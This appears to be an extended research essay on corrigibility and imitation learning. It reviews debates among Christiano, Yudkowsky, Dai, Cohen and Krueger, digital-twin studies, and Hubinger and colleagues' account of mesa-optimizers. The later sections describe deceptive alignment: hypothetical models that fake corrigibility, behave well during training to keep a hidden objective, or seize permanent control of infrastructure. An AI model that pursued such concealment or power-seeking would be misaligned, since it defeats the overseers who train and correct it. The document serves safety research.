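Some AI systems might accept correction only because they share the overseer's long-term goals and expect correction to serve those goals. A slight difference in goals could then turn such a system against its overseer. Christiano's AI would turn itself off because the overseer wants it to at that moment, so it doesn't need the right long-term goals. He thought an AI could easily learn that people don't want their machines to mislead them. An AI that can invent a clever deception should also be able to judge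 whether a plan misleads someone, because judging this should be much easier.

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, doubted that corrigibility would apply to a very persuasive AI. He argued that if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation, no list of forbidden behaviours would be complete. Christiano agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely or knew how to train for it. But he thought people could still be asked the simpler question of whether they want their AI to choose its words to change their values.

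He also admitted that learned corrigibility can itself fail on unusual inputs, so it can't be relied on to prevent such failures. A model that is mistaken about what H wants has a reason to welcome correction, but the strategic transit model already knows what H wants and only pretends to care. Tolerance for error therefore doesn't replace the other two safeguards, which developers need to establish that the model is corrigible.

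More recent work has tried to build corrigibility into an AI's goals. *Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, observes that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes, which suggests that the ravine isn't there by default. The paper proposes a method that can convert almost any goal into a corrigible version, using the AI's predictions of the reward it would get if it could block changes without penalty.

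Nayebi (2025) gives four safety properties strict priority over the AI's task: deference to the operators, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact. He proves that the chance of violating any of them stays bounded even if the AI learns each part of its goal with a small average error and plans slightly worse than it could. This supports Christiano's claim that corrigibility can tolerate error, at least when designers specify the priorities. An imitator has no such separate parts, and a small average error is weak evidence about its motives, because the strategic transit model's average error was also small.

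### Helping aliens, and learning in pieces

Christiano and Alex Zhu tested the idea with a thought experiment that put humans in the AI's place. Suppose people were trying their hardest to be competent, corrigible assistants to some aliens. Could a reasonable course of training from the aliens prepare them to help with a task as large as removing the danger from other AI projects, without causing a catastrophe?

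As Zhu recalled it, Christiano thought human assistants could help the aliens safely, but Zhu had doubts. The humans' brains and cultures would be very different from the aliens', and they might need to know an enormous number of small facts about alien life to avoid a disastrous mistake. Zhu later became more hopeful. He reasoned that there don't seem to be many ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and that the humans could probably recognize those at least as well as the aliens could. They might still make mistakes, but perhaps no more dangerous ones than a large team of aliens would make on its own. He still worried that the assistants might accidentally manipulate the aliens, though a competent operator could perhaps prevent this.

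Zhu's case is good evidence that a helper doesn't need a perfect understanding of the people it helps. But the helpers in it are whole people who can see what they are doing and sincerely want to help. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether an imitator would want to.

Amplification may not allow that. Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) compares being helpful to translating. Translators can use much of what they know about language only when they consider a whole sentence, not when they see one small piece at a time. Similarly, people draw on their sense of how to be helpful and keep the user in control when they think about what a request means and divide it into tasks. If the system divides that job too, it may lose their knowledge of how to do it.

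For example, one copy of H might estimate the electricity costs of the city's data centre while another checks whether its software is compatible with the planning system. A third might compare the salaries of the staff who review the planner's decisions. Each could answer honestly without noticing that the combined plan would give the planner control and remove the people who could take it back.

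The copies may see only small pieces of a task because it is too big for one person, or because the developers want to protect the copies from manipulation. Eric Langlois argued in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems* that small pieces may not provide that protection. A useful system of this kind can probably carry out any computation, as many surprisingly simple systems can. A hostile input could then work like a program that runs on the whole system without corrupting any single copy. Saunders added that giving each copy less information may make such inputs harder to notice. Christiano paid Langlois $3,000 for his argument.

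Another commenter there asked why even the first round of training would preserve alignment in extreme situations, since those are hard to test. Christiano replied that corrigibility would have to be a coherent idea that is easy enough to learn, and that the worst-case techniques would have to work. He thought the first was probable but far from certain, and was less confident about the second. The broad target makes small mistakes about values less worrying, but Dai's objection still applies, because the pieces may contain too little of the person's judgement to hit even that.

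### Evolution and docility

In a comment on the 2018 critique, a reader quoted an interview in which Yudkowsky drew the same comparison with natural selection that Arbital had used for daemons. Humans ended up with hundreds of smaller goals instead of the single goal of spreading their genes, and he expected any current method to have the same result once it produced general intelligence. He thought that even getting an AI to put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe would be 90 percent of the work, if not 99.

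Christiano answered that evolution involved no effort to make humans pursue its goal reliably in new situations, so it was like a developer who makes no effort to prevent catastrophic failures. A real developer would create situations where the intended goal conflicts with other likely goals, or where the AI appears to be unobserved. They would also try to find out what the AI was thinking and use that to design harder tests. So the comparison shows that the problem exists, but not how hard it is to solve.

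He also objected to the assumption that the AI would be far more intelligent than whatever supervised it. Developers could first build a slightly less intelligent system and use it to help train the extremely intelligent one. Even if amplification failed, the overseer would be only a little less intelligent than the model.

He thought that training an AI to be corrigible was more like breeding an animal to be docile than like breeding it to care about a precise goal. He saw a reasonable chance that people could already breed docile superhumans with fairly basic methods. The commenter agreed that the comparison with evolution was weaker because evolution hadn't selected for the desired result, and said that safety researchers at MIRI and OpenAI all believed some engineering could achieve it. The researchers disagreed about what kind of engineering and how much, and the commenter thought the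 docility example was closely connected to that disagreement.

Researchers at MIRI still use the comparison. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, MIRI's Max Harms pointed out that technology has given people more direct ways to get the rewards that evolution attached to reproduction. He expects that repeated self-improvement would distort any grand preferences an AI had about the world, even ones people agree with.

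Christiano's first answer is strong because developers can test for unwanted goals, which did not happen in evolution. His point about docility is weaker. The captive mathematicians in his own story would have looked perfectly docile to breeders who judged them by their behaviour. Breeding superhumans for docility would work only if the breeders could tell real docility from a patient pretence of it, which again requires seeing what the animal, or the AI, is thinking.

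By 2026, researchers can do this in limited cases. Blank and colleagues, for example, traced a model's fondness for an animal to a pattern in its internal activity, but they had given the model that trait themselves, so they knew what to look for. Christiano's overseer would have to find an aim that nobody had put there, in a model that might be trying to hide it. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes two main kinds of tools for controlling what AI systems want, those for studying their behaviour and those for understanding their cognition, but it still lists the opacity of that cognition among the problems to solve.

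## Whether a faithful copy is harder to build than a superhuman system, 2018 to 2019

If developers could copy a trustworthy person exactly, they would have less need to read a model's thoughts. Yudkowsky expected that they could build something dangerous long before they could make such a copy. He argued in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that imitating someone exactly is generally harder than outperforming them. Christiano wrote that he totally agreed, and that this was why he needed other safeguards.

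### Shusaku and the pocket calculator

Yudkowsky's first example was Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master. He thought it would be easier to build a program that beats Shusaku than one that plays so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. A program can win with any sequence of good enough moves. To imitate Shusaku, it has to choose among good moves as he did and make his mistakes about as often as he made them. Suppose that about once every 50 turns, an imitator makes a move that a scholar would recognize as unlike Shusaku's. It could still win, but a scholar who watches it play 100 moves has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one such move.

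His other example was a pocket calculator. A person is much smarter than a calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because that takes all of the calculator's speed and accuracy on top of the person's own abilities. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI that passed a very demanding Turing test would probably be smarter than any human on Earth, because it would need every human ability that a judge could test in addition to whatever abilities it already had.

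The calculator example shows that greater intelligence doesn't bring the ability to imitate, but not that every good imitator is more intelligent than the original. A second calculator imitates the first perfectly without being more intelligent, because it works the same way. Similarly, if training happened to produce a network that thinks much as a person does, the network would need only that person's abilities to imitate them. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds for a different kind of mind that has to work out what a person would do.

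Another reason he expected great power was that a learner can find an exact copy of a person only if it can represent something equivalent to a whole human brain. He saw no way for such a learner to be less than a superintelligence. But a learning method can be powerful enough to find a system without that system being more powerful than a person. Natural selection, for instance, produced human brains without thinking at all.

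### Too late, and already dangerous

Yudkowsky argued that if a perfect imitator requires an extremely powerful AI, iterated amplification faces two problems. First, there may be a long and dangerous period in which people can build harmful systems but not perfect imitators. Second, perfect imitators can't help make that AI safe, because developers need the AI to create them. Developers would therefore already have an unaligned superintelligence when they started the safety scheme.

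The developers could try to contain the system. Yudkowsky thought this would take extremely strong isolation, and that they couldn't even let the system choose which questions to ask people. It would have to learn from a fixed set of examples, which makes learning slower. They could also align the system before telling it to imitate anyone, but he had already objected that they would then hardly need the imitation.

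The remaining option is to accept a worse copy from a weaker AI. Yudkowsky worried that the task would stay enormous until the copy was much worse, and that by then the copy might not be very intelligent, or human, or known to be aligned. Even a good copy of a person with an IQ of 90 thinking for one day seemed to him to need a system that could reason about whole minds of that kind. He thought such a system could do powerful engineering and could do a lot without its operators noticing. So he expected that the scheme would never start if the developers waited for enough computing power, would fail if they used weak AIs, and would kill everyone if they used a superintelligence.

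The target gets harder to copy as amplification proceeds, because later models have to imitate a person together with many assistants. Christiano said in a later discussion that his essay *Against mimicry* was mostly about this case. Even if a network of a given size could copy one person, a few more rounds would produce a demonstrator too complicated for it to copy.

This argument does less damage to Christiano's plan, which didn't need perfect copies, but it explains why he couldn't simply wait for better imitation.

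### Dai and Cohen on the cost of a copy

In his critique, Yudkowsky mentions his earlier arguments about the difficulty of perfect imitation. Wei Dai couldn't find them, so in 2019 he offered his own in the discussion under Michael Cohen's post *Just Imitate Humans?*. The difficulty mattered a great deal to Cohen's plan, because a careful team would have to get its human imitations working before a reckless team built a dangerous agent.

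Dai thought a safe imitation was a much smaller target than a human-level AI of any kind, because only a few of the many possible intelligent minds would act enough like people to be as safe as people. He added that the imitation would need more specific and more expensive data. He was less sure that it would cost more to run, though a smaller target also leaves developers less room to choose an efficient design.

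Cohen replied that the two projects looked about equally hard. An agent that acts in the world has to model the world, including the people in it, while an imitator of a household has to model people who have their own models of the world. The agent also has to plan, which takes extra computation, especially when its opponents plan too.

Dai expected developers to build a superhuman system by using a crude method, such as gradient descent or simulated evolution, to find a much more efficient learner. That learner could then learn about people from relatively little data. To build an imitator, he thought, developers would have to apply the crude method directly to human behaviour, so they would need far more examples of it.

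Cohen thought Dai was comparing a general method with a finished product, since developers could also use the crude method to find an efficient predictor and then let it learn about people. He thought efficient prediction was probably a larger target than efficient agency, because an intelligent agent also needs to predict things and mimicry is much more common in nature than intelligence.

This is a good answer to Dai's argument about learning, but Dai also made an argument about detail. An agent can model people as roughly or as finely as its task requires. An imitator is scored on how closely it matches people, so it may spend effort on details such as a picture that reminds someone of a childhood holiday, or errors caused by a quirk of human physiology. Nobody knows in advance which of these details developers could safely leave out.

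Cohen pointed out that the imitator only has to model people in the situations they will actually face. If a person's job is to watch a video and report anything suspicious, the imitator doesn't have to predict how she would run a spy network. An agent choosing a plan, however, has to consider how people would respond to many plans it never carries out. He thought a slightly inaccurate imitator would mostly get the quirks wrong and keep what matters for the task. Any bias strong enough to affect nearly everyone's routine work would also matter to an agent trying to outwit people.

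Dai asked what would happen if someone questioned an imitation about a childhood that never came up in its training data. Cohen said a good enough imitation would have false childhood memories, but he didn't know how it would produce them. He assumed his imitations could pass a Turing test. He could also imagine safe and fairly capable systems that couldn't quite pass, so he wasn't relying on the exact copies Yudkowsky had in mind.

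### Strategy and values

Comparing particular tasks resolved part of the disagreement. Cohen accepted that an agent trained by reward needs far less data and intelligence than a human imitator to play chess. He thought the same was true of driving, though by a smaller margin, since the main remaining difficulty was predicting people in unusual situations. He did not accept it for taking over the world, because an agent that tried this would have to know how people think strategically, how they would react to each approach and what would arouse their suspicion. Cohen suggested that this might be the crux of their disagreement.

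Dai had argued that killing everyone probably doesn't require a very accurate model of people. He was willing to grant Cohen's point for the sake of argument, but he still thought an AI might find a way to do it. Neither man offered evidence about how much an attacker needs to know. That probably depends on the method. An agent that has to persuade officials to give it power needs to understand them well, whereas one that could release a lethal pathogen might only need to know that people would try to stop it.

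Dai then raised a difference that doesn't depend on strategy. A safe imitation has to get people's values right, while a dangerous agent only has to know that people want something different from what it wants and are therefore likely to resist.

Cohen gave four reasons why moderate errors about values wouldn't matter much:

- An imitator that knew how its values differed from a real person's would have to contain an accurate model of that person as well as its own values. The accurate model alone would be simpler and would predict better.
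- Complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error about a person, and small errors don't add up to it.
- Operators could reward the imitations for doing their work and withhold rewards if they didn't. Imitations that were fairly content would have to be very unlike people to organize a rebellion.
- People pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, so imitations with somewhat wrong values would too.

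On the first point, Cohen is right that an imitator like the strategic transit model has an extra part. But developers benefit only if training finds the simpler model, or removes the extra part after finding the strategic one. The other three reasons assume that the imitator's errors are small in the ways that matter for its motives, and a good score doesn't establish that.

### A head start and how to use it

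Dai also doubted that imitations would be effective enough to stop a dangerous agent, even if both were ready at the same time. In his example, an agent and an imitator each try to trick a particular person with a fraudulent email, and each can model one human perfectly. The agent has a great advantage despite this equal predictive ability. It models the target, tries thousands of emails on the model and sends the best one. The imitator models a human employee, who has only an ordinary person's vague idea of what the target would believe.

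Cohen agreed about the advantage but thought it mattered less than timing. He called the amount of experience needed to predict human behaviour well h, and the further experience an agent needs before it can take over the world d. The imitator is ready after about h and the agent after h + d. He first thought the important question was whether d is much smaller than h, but then withdrew this and turned to computing power.

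If the careful team has f times as much computing power as the reckless one, it reaches h in at most 1/f of the time the reckless team needs to build a dangerous agent. With ten times as much, it could be running roughly ten human-level imitations when the agent appears, and probably many more, since training a model usually takes far more computation than using it. Cohen didn't know how many imitations would be enough to prevent disaster. He was pretty sure that seven billion would be, with one to watch each person on Earth. He could imagine becoming confident that 1,000 would be enough, or even ten if they could earn money and buy computers to run more imitations.

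Dai pointed out that the reckless team could do the same. Before its agent was able to take over the world, the team could sell the agent's services for jobs that require little understanding of people, and use the income to buy computers. Cohen called this a good point. Dai's point weakens his case considerably, because he assumed in his calculation that the reckless team gets nothing from its agent until the agent is dangerous.

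Dai also proposed a way to narrow the gap. In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (August 2019), he noted that human imitations can be faster and cheaper than people "but not smarter". Oracles may be smarter, but they need a person to act on their answers, which is slow. A human imitation that could consult an oracle would reduce both weaknesses. Cohen liked the idea and suggested giving the household a computer that runs a separate predictor. The imitated employee could then ask how the target of the fraudulent email would respond, which would help with writing it. But the system would then depend on a second powerful predictor that doesn't imitate anyone, so the argument that the system does only what a decent person would do would no longer cover all of it.

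A careful team might not have to build its system first if governments could slow its competitors. Cohen and Hutter suggest that regulators may want to know that some kinds of algorithm pose an extinction risk and others don't. With such regulation, people might use imitation even if it were the slower method.

### Skill before fidelity

Progress in Go fits Yudkowsky's example. Programs have been beating the best human players for about a decade, and AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without copying human players. Newer systems also outperform most experts on some well-defined problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and the method doesn't have to match a human's.

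But developers built the most general systems from human writing rather than self-play. They first trained language models to predict enormous amounts of it, then used rewards to make the models better at particular kinds of work. This fits Cohen's view that a system can't learn much about the world without learning about people, and counts against Dai's expectation that an efficient learner would come first and need little human data. Today, even a reckless team that doesn't care about imitation starts with a fairly good imitator of human text.

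Researchers have separately tested whether these models can copy a particular person, using "digital twins". *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a digital twin as a model that is built from one person's real responses and is meant to answer new questions as that person would. People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answers the same questions a couple of weeks later. A score of 100 percent means the twin predicts a person's answers as well as that person's own earlier answers do.

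Early results looked impressive. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 people from interviews. The twins reached 86 percent on that scale when the researchers both interviewed and surveyed the participants. Twin-2K-500, a 2025 project by Toubia and colleagues, collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Its twins were right 71.7 percent of the time, or about 88 percent of the human benchmark.

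A twin can score this well with almost no information about the individual. Suppose people rate a proposal from 0 to 100 and the average is 60. Anna gives it 70 and Ben gives it 50. A program that predicts 60 for both is off by 10 points each time, which makes it 90 percent accurate even though it can't distinguish Anna from Ben.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, checked for this in four public datasets by comparing the models' predictions with a rule that predicts the average human answer to each question for everyone. The rule was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. They then subtracted each question's average from every answer and measured how well the models predicted the remainder, which is how each person differs from the average.

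| Dataset | Share of the differences between people that the model explains | Spread of the model's answers, relative to human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 58% |
| Later studies of people from the same pool | 4.4% | 63% |
| 210 social-science experiments | 1.8% | 49% |
| Survey on the 2016 US election | 10.8% | 99% |

Some of these differences are noise, because a person may answer differently next month for no particular reason. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, so Ahn and colleagues could estimate that about 61 percent of the variation is stable. Most of the stable part is specific to particular questions rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers. Participants' earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of this question-specific part, compared with about 10 percent for the model.

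The same work distinguishes passing as some human from copying a particular one. If someone shuffles a model's answers among the participants, the answers look just as human because their averages and spread stay the same, but each is now matched to the wrong person. In the later studies, further training on human answers similarly made the model's answers more convincing as a group but made the model a worse copy of each person. The spread of its answers rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, while the question-specific signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points.

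Other researchers found much the same. Wang and colleagues report that digital twins can reproduce the average results of behavioural experiments but give little information about which people depart from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether models can fill in a personality questionnaire as a given person would. According to the paper, a low average error isn't evidence of individualized behaviour. In many of its tests, the models stayed close to what people in general would answer. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

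These studies are limited tests of Yudkowsky's claim. The newest models that Ahn and colleagues compared, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the strongest. But they did no better than the older GPT-4.1, so a lack of general ability doesn't seem to have been the problem. The models may have lacked information. Even a far more intelligent model couldn't work out from someone's age, income and personality scores whether she likes coriander. Some information did go unused, since a simple statistical method that could also learn from other participants' answers to each question explained 9 percent of the differences in the later studies and 15 percent in Twin-2K-500. None of these studies trained a model on the years of detailed records that Cohen's plan would collect from a household.

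The results therefore support Yudkowsky's first consequence better than his second. Superhuman skill at some tasks has arrived well before faithful copies of individuals, as he expected. But a shortage of information about a person is a different obstacle from a shortage of intelligence, so a system that overcomes the first need not be a superintelligence. With enough records of the right kind, a modest model might do much better.

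It is also unclear how closely a model must copy a particular person to be safe. Yudkowsky's guarantee came from a particular trusted person, such as Christiano, so it doesn't cover a model that gives average answers. For Cohen, any well-adjusted household would do. If nearly every transit planner would refuse to hand over the city's data centre permanently, a model that predicts the average planner will refuse too, even if it can't tell one planner from another.

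The evidence is mixed on values, the part of a person that Dai cared about most. Ten of the Twin-2K-500 questions asked whether participants supported various policies, which is about as close as these surveys come to asking about values. On those questions, the model recovered roughly a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences between participants, compared with less than 1 percent on the other questions. It captured opinions better than quirks, as Cohen would have hoped, but still missed most of the differences between people's opinions. The surveys also didn't test what participants would do if they had the power to impose these policies.

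## Whether learning to copy a planner yields a different planner, 2019

In a short post from January 2019, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger worried that an imitator might learn how people plan without learning the limits that keep their plans safe. He suspected that others had already noticed the problem, though he knew of no written account, and he found it one of the more troubling open issues for several alignment proposals.

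### A planner without limits

Krueger's argument has three steps:

- A flexible model with a simplicity prior that learns to imitate human decisions should come to approximate the process that produces them, and that process involves planning.
- The model probably won't learn exactly the right process.
- It may therefore plan towards something other than what the person wants. Such a planner would probably pursue instrumental goals, which help with almost any aim (gathering resources is one), and could be dangerous.

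The first step relies on the simplicity prior, the learner's preference for short explanations. A model could reproduce H's 10,000 answers about transit planning by storing them in a table, but the table would be very long and have no entry for a new question. A program that predicts the results of each option and picks the best one might be much shorter and can also handle new questions. The learner will therefore tend to find a planner.

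Krueger's example of a mistake is that the model might learn the person's kind of planning without its restrictions. The person may look only a certain number of steps ahead, or may have a utility function (a measure of how good each outcome is) with an upper limit.

Suppose H considers only the next ten years. The planning system could take permanent control of the city's land registry, which would lose 30 units of benefit now and gain 1 unit every year afterwards. H counts a gain of 10 against a loss of 30 and leaves the registry alone. A planner with no horizon, which values distant years as much as near ones, takes the registry, because the gains from any permanent source of influence eventually exceed any one-time loss. But the two planners agree about next year's bus timetable, because its effects end within ten years.

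Losing a limit on utility matters most when choices involve risk. Suppose a new bus line is certain to bring 1 unit, while a reckless scheme has one chance in a million of bringing ten million units. Without a limit, the scheme is worth 10 units on average and beats the bus line. If H's utility cannot exceed 100 units, the scheme is worth at most 0.0001 units to H, so H builds the bus line.

Krueger noted that the argument applies to any demonstrator, human or not, whose decisions look like long-range planning. This includes H with a large team of assistants. A commenter thought that Christiano's latest version of amplification avoided the problem, because it imitated only a small part of human behaviour that a model could hopefully learn exactly. But the commenter added that the problem would return in later rounds of distillation, where an amplified overseer would have to look inside the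 model and train it away from harmful plans.

Krueger listed three reasons why the problem might be less serious than it sounds. People may base their decisions on information the model lacks, so the model may learn something very different from their planning. Mistakes in the imitation may be relatively harmless. And developers could choose a model design that can't plan, though such a model might be bad at imitating people who do. He was very unsure how much the issue mattered.

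### A judge as capable as the imitator

Taylor replied that an argument that imitation is safe should rest on a discriminator, which serves the same function as Eva in Christiano's game. If the person is corrigible and the imitator isn't, the imitator's actions should reveal the difference.

Her example was a person who could take over an AI laboratory by force but never does so in the training data. A discriminator doesn't have to be very capable to predict that the person wouldn't do it in a new situation either. If the imitator attempted a takeover, perhaps because it had modeled the person's decisions incorrectly, the discriminator would classify the action as out of character.

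Subtler takeovers would be harder to spot, so Taylor wanted the discriminator to have access to the imitator's internal states. She reasoned that noticing that a plan is harmful, and that the person wouldn't make it, is no harder than inventing the plan, so a discriminator at least as capable as the imitator could do both. She expected the real problems with imitation to be subtler than an imitator that is wrong about how the person makes decisions and starts gathering power.

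Krueger didn't think it was realistic to count on such a discriminator. One might exist eventually, but he was concerned with what would happen if people tried to build imitators in the coming decades, possibly under a deadline. His core argument, as he saw it, was only that a simplicity prior favours something like planning over something like a table of answers.

Taylor's reply is better as a description of what safe imitation would require than as a defence of ordinary imitation training, which has no discriminator. A discriminator that reads internal states is also close to Christiano's informed overseer, and it would need the same tools for understanding a model's computation, which nobody had.

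### What the records rule out

Cohen responded to Krueger's post later in 2019, while discussing his own plan to use imitations of people. He first took the worry to be that a model would learn how humans plan before it learned what they want, and would then plan like a human towards some inhuman goal. He didn't think this would cause an existential catastrophe, because human-like planning for roughly human-like goals looks nothing like taking over the world. Krueger replied that he meant superhuman planning, which he presumed was simpler than human planning under most reasonable priors.

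Cohen then described a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses include, for every goal g, that the person is a very powerful planner pursuing g. For most goals, such a planner would take over the world or do something similarly drastic. People's recorded behaviour includes nothing like this, so the data immediately eliminate these hypotheses. A hypothesis with human-like planning and a slightly wrong goal might survive for a while, but Cohen couldn't see how one with dangerously powerful planning would.

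He accepted that a good imitator would be a mesa-optimizer. He said that people are optimizers, though weak, conservative and lazy ones that avoid having too large an impact, and that the purpose of imitating them is to get an optimizer with the same qualities.

The elimination can be fast. Suppose the unlimited planner takes 10 fewer bits to describe than H's planner because it has no horizon and so needs no rule about when to stop. The simplicity prior then favours it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Suppose also that, wherever the two planners disagree, H's planner gives H's actual choice a probability of 0.9 and the unlimited planner gives it 0.1. Each such decision in the records multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of H's planner. The unlimited planner is still slightly ahead after three of these decisions, at 1.4 to 1, but after the fourth H's planner leads by more than 6 to 1.

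Decisions that the planners would make the same way don't change the odds between them, however many the records contain. So Cohen's argument requires records in which H passes up opportunities that an unlimited planner would take. Ordinary life offers many small opportunities to gain money or influence, so an unlimited planner that took all of them would be easy to rule out. One that waits until it is likely to succeed would be harder to rule out. If every takeover attempt in H's position would have failed, even a ruthless planner would have made none, and the records can't show what it would do with a better opportunity.

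Krueger called Cohen's point "a very good argument" and said he was still deciding how decisive it was.

### What a network learns first

Cohen's predictor compares complete hypotheses, but Krueger's doubt was about neural networks. He thought they often learn through a series of "aha" moments, in which they find or revise a very general explanation, and that between these they more or less memorize the cases that don't yet fit. A network might learn to plan in one such moment and only later learn that human planning is bounded and relies on particular shortcuts. The interval between the two would be dangerous, because the network would plan, but not yet as a human does.

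Another commenter on Cohen's plan predicted a similar course. At first, the imitator would be a jumble of rules of thumb that does fairly well. To imitate people better, it would eventually have to become something like an agent, but the first agent to form wouldn't be an accurate copy of a human. Further training could then make its values more human, but the commenter thought it more likely to make the agent smarter, so that it could copy people better by predicting them better. The result would resemble a human with more random and alien values, who might also be more rational.

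Cohen doubted that the methods of the time produced mesa-optimizers. He also cited a mathematical result about a predictor that always uses the most probable hypothesis given the data. If its prior gives the truth a nonzero probability, its predictions become arbitrarily close to the truth with enough data, even about events far in the future. But the result doesn't establish how much data is enough, so it can't rule out a dangerous period before that point. It also assumes that the predictor can represent the person exactly, which a real network probably can't.

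The interval need not be harmful. While a network learns from a fixed set of records, its answers affect only its score. If it plans without H's horizon and this shows in its predictions, training corrects it. The interval becomes dangerous if developers use the model too early, as they might in a hurried round of amplification, or if the model plans how to avoid being corrected by training. Christiano's hidden agents in the universal prior similarly predict accurately until a lie would benefit them, but here the planner forms in the network itself.

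### Optimizers that training produces

Five months after Krueger's post, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues analysed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) and introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". Krueger later added a note to his post saying that it can be read as arguing that imitating a planner is especially likely to produce a mesa-optimizer, since a competent imitator should recover the planning process.

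*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Whether a system qualifies depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. In machine learning, the training algorithm is the base optimizer, and the score it optimizes is the base objective. If the trained network also searches, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it searches with is its mesa-objective, which no programmer chose. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

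Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why training might favour networks that search. One is that a search procedure can be a compact way to store complicated behaviour, much as Krueger suggested. The other is that search copes well with variety, which they illustrate with a simple model. Training has a total of P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the options that remain. It can spend f(x) of them on finding a network that does x bits of search of its own on each task. It divides the rest among N kinds of task, each of which needs different behaviour. The best x maximizes

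(P − f(x)) / N + x

Say P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 2 kinds of task, the best network does 1 bit of search, out of about 500 bits of optimization that go into each task. With 20 kinds, it does 10 bits out of 55, and with 60 kinds, 30 out of about 32. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It suggests that a program that imitates people in all kinds of situations is more likely to contain a mesa-optimizer than one that only labels pictures.

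Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that predicting a person may require something like human judgement inside the network, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". A network that can reason about how people optimize could probably use the same machinery to do its own optimizing. This supports the first step of Krueger's argument. But they note that developers often use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours a network of finely tuned rules of thumb. They were certain that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

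A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective both on past training data and in new situations. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. For example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Both objectives score equally well until the agent enters a maze with a blue door.

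Hubinger and colleagues expect pseudo-alignment to come before robust alignment. A network can pursue a stand-in for the base objective, such as redness, as soon as it can predict how its actions affect that stand-in. To be robustly aligned, it must also learn how the stand-in relates to the base objective. In their comparison with evolution, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain would not. Their argument, which they call informal, gives a more definite mechanism for Krueger's order of learning.

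Cohen was fairly optimistic that developers could weed out mesa-optimizers by favouring functions that run fast or use little memory. Hubinger and colleagues agree that penalizing slow computation should discourage search, but they warn that if the network searches anyway, the penalty favours proxy objectives that are quick to compute over the objective that the developers intended.

### Deceptive alignment

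An unlimited planner that reveals its aims during training is in effect a pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizer that training can still correct. In deceptive alignment, the planner avoids correction by performing well, as the strategic transit model does.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts in the bottom left corner of a nine-square grid. The base objective is to reach corner A as quickly as possible, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as it can. There are two training episodes and then three in real use. If the agent goes to B during training, an update gives it the base objective, and it goes to A from then on. An agent that knows this can go to B immediately and reach it once in total, or it can go to A in both training episodes, keep its objective and then reach B three times. It therefore reaches B more often by behaving perfectly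 in training.

Cohen's elimination argument doesn't rule out a deceptive model. It rules out the hypothesis that the *person* is a powerful planner pursuing g, because that hypothesis predicts things people don't do. A deceptive model can pursue g itself and still predict the person correctly, so it fits the records as well as a faithful imitator does. Which of the two training produces then depends on how easily it finds each kind of model.

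Hubinger and colleagues name three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The model's objective extends beyond the next update to its parameters.
- The model can represent the fact that training selects it for some objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
- The model expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does itself.

Imitation training doesn't obviously produce the first condition. Hubinger and colleagues think long-range objectives are most plausible when the training setup rewards them, for example because actions in one episode affect later ones. An imitator's answers have no such effects when it learns from a fixed record. Krueger's example suggests another way the condition could be met. People make plans that cover years, so a model that copies their planning, but not the limit on how far ahead they plan,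 might acquire an objective that reaches past the next update.

The second condition is easier to meet. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that forecasts technology stocks and receives data about current AI, from which it could infer its own situation. An imitator that predicts what people write will also encounter descriptions of how developers train AI systems. The third condition concerns only what the model expects, so a mistaken belief that training is about to end would satisfy it. The model also doesn't have to recognize the end of training when it comes. In the grid, an agent that couldn't tell the episodes apart would do best by choosing B at random a little more than half the time.

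### Learning the objective or learning about it

Whether a model becomes deceptive depends partly on how it absorbs the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues credit Christiano with distinguishing between internalizing an objective and modelling it. Internalizing the objective changes what the model pursues, but a model that only represents the objective as a fact about its situation can keep its existing aim.

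Once the model aims only to satisfy the training process, its own objective has little influence on its outputs, so training puts little pressure on that objective to change. Hubinger and colleagues call this crystallization. The commenter on Cohen's plan used it to explain how further training could make an imitator smarter while leaving its values alien. Cohen had wondered whether updates would keep making such a model more likely to blend in and less likely to betray its operators. The commenter answered that the model's values don't affect its behaviour at that stage, because it acts on its beliefs about what training rewards.

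The outcome may then depend on whether the model learns what training rewards before updates fix its objective. If it does, it can become deceptive. Updates also don't have to improve its alignment. After an attempted betrayal, they might instead improve its planning until it no longer makes detectable mistakes.

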